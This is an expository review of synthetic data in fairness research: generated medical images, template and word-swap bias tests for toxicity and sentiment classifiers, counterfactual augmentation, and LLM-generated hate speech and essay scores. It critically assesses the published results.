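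To test this, the researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data and asked two radiologists to rate generated X-rays of patients in those groups without knowing the source. On a scale from 1 to 5, realism averaged 4.17 for CompDiff, 2.36 for a version of RoentGen-v2 trained on the same data, and 4.92 for real X-rays. They also rated how well the images matched the requested findings, from −2 to 2. CompDiff scored 0.47, RoentGen-v2 −0.05 and real X-rays 0.75. The 96 assessments, spread over 16 groups, are too few to show whether the disease looked right in any particular group.

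Large differences in image realism had only a small effect on training. Classifiers trained on CompDiff's images alone had an average AUC of 0.796 on real Boston X-rays, compared with 0.785 for those trained on RoentGen-v2's. Among classifiers pretrained on synthetic images and fine-tuned on real ones, those that used CompDiff's images usually performed better on the groups for which RoentGen-v2's had given the worst results.

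The table compares the designs of the main studies.

| Study | Tests outside the training source | Smallest groups | Check of the generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ktena and colleagues, X-rays | One institution | 30 people with one race label | No expert ratings |
| Ktena and colleagues, skin | Australia and Colombia | At most 100 training images of one sex | Three dermatologists, all groups together |
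| Moroianu and colleagues | Four collections, three with results by group | 2,452 training X-rays of Asian patients | Classifiers for age, sex and race |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, CT | None | A few patients | Classifiers for age, sex and disease |
| Sagers and colleagues, 2022 | None | 37 test images | Researchers selected the images |
| Sagers and colleagues, 2023 | None | 32 test images per range of skin types | No expert ratings |
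| Shabu and colleagues | None | No results by skin tone | Image statistics only |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, CompDiff | One collection | 47 training images | Two radiologists, on groups absent from training |

CompDiff has the best check of the images, and Moroianu and colleagues ran the widest range of outside tests. But CompDiff's training results only compare one generator with another, so they show which is more useful for rare groups, not how much either adds to the real X-rays.

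## Text classifiers: swapped words and generated sentences

A program can replace "Canadian" with "gay" and leave the rest of a sentence unchanged, whereas an image generator that lengthens a man's hair may also give him a beard. Testers who swap words therefore don't need raters to look for side effects or a regression to adjust for them.

Swapping a word can change what the rest of the sentence means. People also often reveal who they are through grammar, spelling or topic, which swapping single words leaves intact.

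### One sentence, several groups

Suppose a website removes comments that a classifier scores above 0.5 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester writes three sentences with a blank, fills each blank with four different words and gets these hypothetical scores:

| Word | "I am a ___ person" | "___ people are just like everyone else" | "I hate all ___ people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
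| young | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Muslim | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| gay | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The sentences in the first two columns are harmless, so a score above 0.5 there is a false positive. The false positive rate is 0% for "Canadian" and "young", 50% for "Muslim" and 100% for "gay", and 37.5% overall. To summarise the variation, the tester can add up the distances between each word's rate and the overall rate, which gives 37.5 + 37.5 + 12.5 + 62.5 = 150 percentage points. The sum would be zero if every word had the same rate.

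A different threshold would not solve the problem. The hateful sentence scores highest whichever group is named, so the classifier ranks sentences about any one group correctly. But "Gay people are just like everyone else" scores 0.71 and "I hate all Canadian people" scores 0.68, so any threshold that removes the hateful sentence also removes the harmless one.

### Wikipedia comments about identity

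In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) links the finding to Perspective, Google's tool for scoring comments.

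The cause was a correlation in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, about 58% of those containing the word were toxic.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues filled templates with about 50 identity terms, producing 77,000 synthetic sentences, half of them toxic. To reduce it, they retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra human-written passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen because they contained the terms most over-represented in toxic comments. They assumed the passages were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. They also matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a control classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead.

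| Training data | AUC, real comments | AUC, templates | Sum of false positive differences | Sum of false negative differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| With chosen passages | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 | 30.7 |

The sums probably cover all ten training runs, since 50 terms with rates between 0 and 1 can't produce a sum of 74 in a single test. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to 11. The control shows that the choice of passages mattered, not just the amount of text. The passages also added outside information about how people use these words.

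The AUC on real comments shows that the classifier lost almost no accuracy, but only the templates measured the bias.

### Names and emotions

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) applied the method to 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition. Each system rated the strength of an emotion in a tweet from 0 to 1. The researchers built 8,640 sentences by filling the blanks in 11 templates, such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", with names common among African Americans or European Americans, or with pairs such as "my mom" and "my dad". The teams ran their systems on these sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. The test only compares scores within pairs, so nobody had to decide how sad each sentence was.

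The table shows how many systems gave significantly higher scores to one group.

| Rating | Systems | Women | Men | African American names | European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Positive sentiment | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

A significant gender difference appeared in 167 systems (76%) and a significant race difference in 186 (85%). The differences in these systems were small, averaging 0.03 or less, although the largest for a single pair was 0.34. A shift of 0.03 would rarely change a decision unless the score was close to a threshold.

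A system without a significant difference could still be sensitive to gender. Among the systems that scored anger, those with no significant bias changed their scores by about 0.04 when the gender changed, more than twice as much as the others. They showed no significant bias because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of them also did poorly on real tweets.

### Rewording the templates

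The results of these tests depend on how the researcher phrases the templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from both earlier studies while keeping their meaning. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". They then tested classifiers they had trained themselves.

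Thirteen of 40 reworded sentiment templates led to a different conclusion about gender bias. In the toxicity test, rewording lowered the sum of false positive differences by 25% and raised the sum of false negative differences by 127%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports findings consistent with these for a wider range of models.

The direction of the bias was more stable than these figures suggest. Only one of the 13 changed verdicts reversed direction, from higher scores for men to higher scores for women. In the other 12, a difference became or stopped being significant, which can happen when its size changes only slightly. Auditors can probably trust the direction of a bias if they use dozens of phrasings and report the spread of results, but probably not a precise figure based on a handful of templates.

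### Retraining on swapped sentences

Counterfactual data augmentation uses the same swaps to change the training data. A program copies each sentence that mentions a group, replaces the group word in the copy and keeps the label.

Suppose 640 training comments contain "gay", 370 of them toxic (58%), and 600 contain "straight", 60 of them toxic (10%). After the program has added a swapped copy of each comment, each word appears in 1,240 comments, 430 of them toxic (35%). The training data no longer links one word to toxicity more than the other. But "straight" is now a much stronger sign of toxicity than before, so the classifier may remove more harmless comments about straight people, which would be a case of levelling down. Adding harmless examples of the word that is over-represented in toxic comments, as Dixon and colleagues did, avoids this.

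Swapping single words works reasonably well in English but produces bad grammar in many other languages. In Spanish, changing "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) to refer to a woman requires changing all three words, to "la ingeniera experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated this in four steps:

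1. Analyse how the words in the sentence depend on one another.
2. Change the gender of one noun.
3. Use a statistical model of grammatical agreement to work out which other words must change.
4. Put those words into their new forms.

In tests against sentences corrected by native speakers, about 90% of the other words had the right form in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

The team then trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases. Before the swaps, the Spanish model assigned "el ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) about 41 times the probability of "la ingeniera buena". After the grammatical swaps, the ratio fell to 7. On average over the four languages, the team's measure of stereotyping, the logarithm of this ratio, shrank by a factor of 2.5.

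Plain word-swapping did not help in this example, leaving a ratio of about 47. The paper's table gives plain swapping a stereotyping score of 6.2, but the probabilities in the same table imply 3.8, close to the original 3.7. Plain swapping also made the model's grammar worse, since the incorrect "el ingeniera bueno" became about twice as likely as the correct masculine phrase. The experiment used language models rather than classifiers, so it doesn't show how much the swaps would reduce classification accuracy.

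### Training a model to rewrite sentences

Word lists also fail in English when several words refer to the same person. One tool changed "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" to "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, paid people to rewrite 98,583 passages to change a person's gender, race or age, and trained a model on the results. The model can change every related word in a long passage, such as turning Queen Victoria into King Victor throughout.

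The researchers pretrained a language model, FairBERTa, on text altered by the rewriting model, then fine-tuned both FairBERTa and the ordinary RoBERTa on rewritten examples from several language tasks. To measure bias, they counted how often a classifier's answer changed when the rewriting model altered the test sentence. The table compares fine-tuning on original and rewritten examples.

| Model and pretraining text | Answers that change: original | Answers that change: rewritten | Task score: original | Task score: rewritten |
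|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 4.75% | 4.08% | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 4.66% | 3.23% | 84.3 | 83.9 |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 4.25% | 3.39% | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| FairBERTa, 160 GB | 3.57% | 3.19% | 84.7 | 84.1 |

In the pretraining comparison, FairBERTa changed fewer answers than RoBERTa and scored as well or better. Fine-tuning on rewritten examples reduced the share of changed answers by 0.84 percentage points on average, but it also lowered the average task score by 0.7 points. Qian and colleagues' conclusion that fairness improves with no loss of performance therefore holds only for pretraining.

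The bias test also favours the retrained classifiers, because the same model rewrote both the training examples and the test sentences. If that model handles some groups badly, the test will not detect the resulting bias. The share of changed answers does not show whether the changes favoured any group.

A general-purpose language model can now do the rewriting without special training. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) compared this approach with plain swapping on short sentences about people and their professions. Plain swapping reduced the gender gap from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points but lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 95.6%. Paraphrases that also swapped the gender reduced the gap less, to 1.9 points, but raised accuracy to 99.1%. Because the sentences were short and uniform, these results are weak evidence of how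 either method would work on real text.

### Hate speech written by language models

Language models can also write whole new examples. One widely used collection, ToxiGen, has about 274,000 machine-written toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, and *When to Invoke* (2026) still uses it to test fairness. But these models have biases of their own. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), they tend not to write some kinds of abuse, and the text they do write has skewed sentiment.

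In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get more varied text by telling language models whom to imitate. They had GPT-4o infer descriptions of speakers from hateful posts on the forum 4chan, added general descriptions from another collection, and selected 2,285 that differed as much as possible from one another. Eight language models then wrote positive and negative statements about 34 groups in the voice of each speaker. The 1.24 million requests yielded 791,000 valid samples. Several AI judges labeled these as hateful or not, and the researchers selected 67,000, balanced by group, for training.

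They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The next table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, after retraining four existing detectors on the synthetic text. Language models wrote the text in the HateBenchSet test set, while the other three test sets contain people's social media posts.

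| Detector | HateBenchSet (machine-written) | Average of three human-written sets |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | −0.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report significant improvements for all four detectors, but these are averages over the four test sets, and most of the gain comes from the machine-written set. The detectors got much better at recognising hate speech written by language models but hardly better at recognising hate speech written by people, which is the realism gap in text.

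The researchers compared results by group only on HateBenchSet. They examined 12 groups for which a small language model detected hate speech badly. Training on the 67,000 examples raised the model's average F1 for these groups from 28% to 80% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst of them from 29.5 to 20.8 points. But before training, its average F1 over the four test sets was only 9%, so most of the gain in F1 came from learning the task at all. HateXplain, one of the human-written sets, also records which group each post targets, so researchers could use it to test whether the gaps narrow on real posts.

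Retraining looked more useful for new topics. Retraining Cardiff-RoBERTa on just 540 generated examples about subjects such as vaccines, masks and the attack on the US Capitol raised its F1 on all six topics in a separate benchmark. The gap between topics narrowed as its score on the worst topic rose from 41% to 62%.

Tests made of generated sentences can also mislead. On HateBenchSet, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 93% for statements about Christians and 64% for statements about straight people. Like the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), F1 depends on how common the positive label is, so part of such a gap can come from a difference in how much of each group's test text is hateful. A detector that finds 80% of hateful statements and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 84% if half the statements are hateful, but 73% if a fifth are. Comparing false positive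 and false negative rates for each group would avoid this problem.

### Real essays with machine-made scores

Some developers keep the real text and generate only the labels. In *Cyborg Data*, North and Ormerod (2025) did this with 25,996 essays by American school students, which human graders had scored from 1 to 6. They trained a large language model on 10% of the training essays, had it score the other 90%, and trained two small models on the combined scores. On a measure of agreement with human graders, one small model reached 0.809, compared with 0.813 when people had scored every essay. The other reached 0.817, compared with 0.844.

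The machine-made scores were lower than the human ones. The table shows how the average score in the training data varied with how many essays people had scored.

| Students | All scored by people | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 2.72 | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| Native speakers | 3.40 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| With a disability | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Without a disability | 3.48 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
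| Economically disadvantaged | 3.05 | 2.96 | 2.99 |
| Not disadvantaged | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.58 |
| Black | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| White | 3.45 | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 3.18 | 2.96 | 2.99 |

North and Ormerod write that scores were lower for every demographic group when the synthetic share was larger, and that the effect was stronger for groups with historically lower grades. Their averages only partly support this. With 10% human scores, the average fell for 13 of the 14 groups but rose slightly for English learners, and the gap between disadvantaged students and others narrowed from 0.64 to 0.59. With 20% human scores, the gap widened to 0.66.

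The gap may be narrower partly because the large model rarely gave the top score, which would limit the scores of the groups that do best. American Indian and Alaska Native students had the clearest loss, but they wrote only 68 of the 15,594 training essays.

These figures describe the training data, not the scores the small models later gave to new essays. One of those models scored new essays higher overall when its training data included the synthetic scores, even though those were low. North and Ormerod don't break that model's results down by group, so the experiment can't show whether the bias in the labels carried over to its scores.

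### Swaps that change the meaning

A counterfactual pair is a fair test only if both sentences should get the same score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of "black power", which becomes a white supremacist slogan when a program replaces "black" with "white". A classifier that scores the two alike is wrong about one of them. The paper proposes a training method that penalises a classifier for scoring the two sentences in a pair differently. It suggests leaving out toxic comments to avoid many of the pairs that should get different scores, but this would not exclude a harmless comment about black power.

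Words with several senses cause nonsense of another kind, as when a program that swaps "straight" and "gay" finds someone going straight home.

A person's demographic group is sometimes relevant to the answer, so *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) combines two types of test. One changes a person's name or description and checks whether a language model's yes/no decision about them changes. The other checks whether the model distinguishes cases where people should get equal treatment from cases where a demographic difference matters. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only helpfulness made the bias worse across these tests.

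### Do template results predict errors on real posts?

Templates are short and blunt, so one word can have a large influence on the score. Suppose the word "gay" multiplies a classifier's odds of "toxic" by 7.4. In a short sentence that would otherwise score 12%, this raises the score to 50%. In a long, friendly comment that would otherwise score 0.25%, it raises the score to only 1.8%, and the website keeps the comment. The classifier has the same bias in both cases, but the false positive rate on templates greatly overstates the rate on long comments.

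Generated text is less stilted but still differs from real posts. Human raters thought 59% of the PersonaHate samples were written by people. They gave the samples an average of 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for real posts. A test on generated text can also rank classifiers differently from one on real posts. On the generated text in HateBenchSet, Llama Guard 3 had a higher F1 than the older Detoxify-BERT, about 85% compared with 75%. On Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of real social media comments, it had a lower one, 56% compared with 72%. The two collections also define hate speech differently, which may explain part of the change in ranking.

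Researchers have therefore moved towards real comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had people label the groups mentioned in a large set of online comments, then used the labelled comments to find new and subtler biases in public models. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 56 language models on 2,000 real comments, half of which mention Black people and half White people. These comments are not counterfactual pairs, so a model's results may differ between the halves because of what the comments say about each group.

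All these tests use text about a group, and a classifier can pass them while treating text by members of that group unfairly. Perspective, for example, gave a toxicity score of 95 out of 100 to "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English is an inoffensive way to say "I saw him yesterday". The sentence contains no group word for a template to swap. A tester could have a language model rewrite whole comments in another dialect, but this would change many words at once and perhaps the tone, so someone who knows both dialects would have to check that the two versions mean the same thing.
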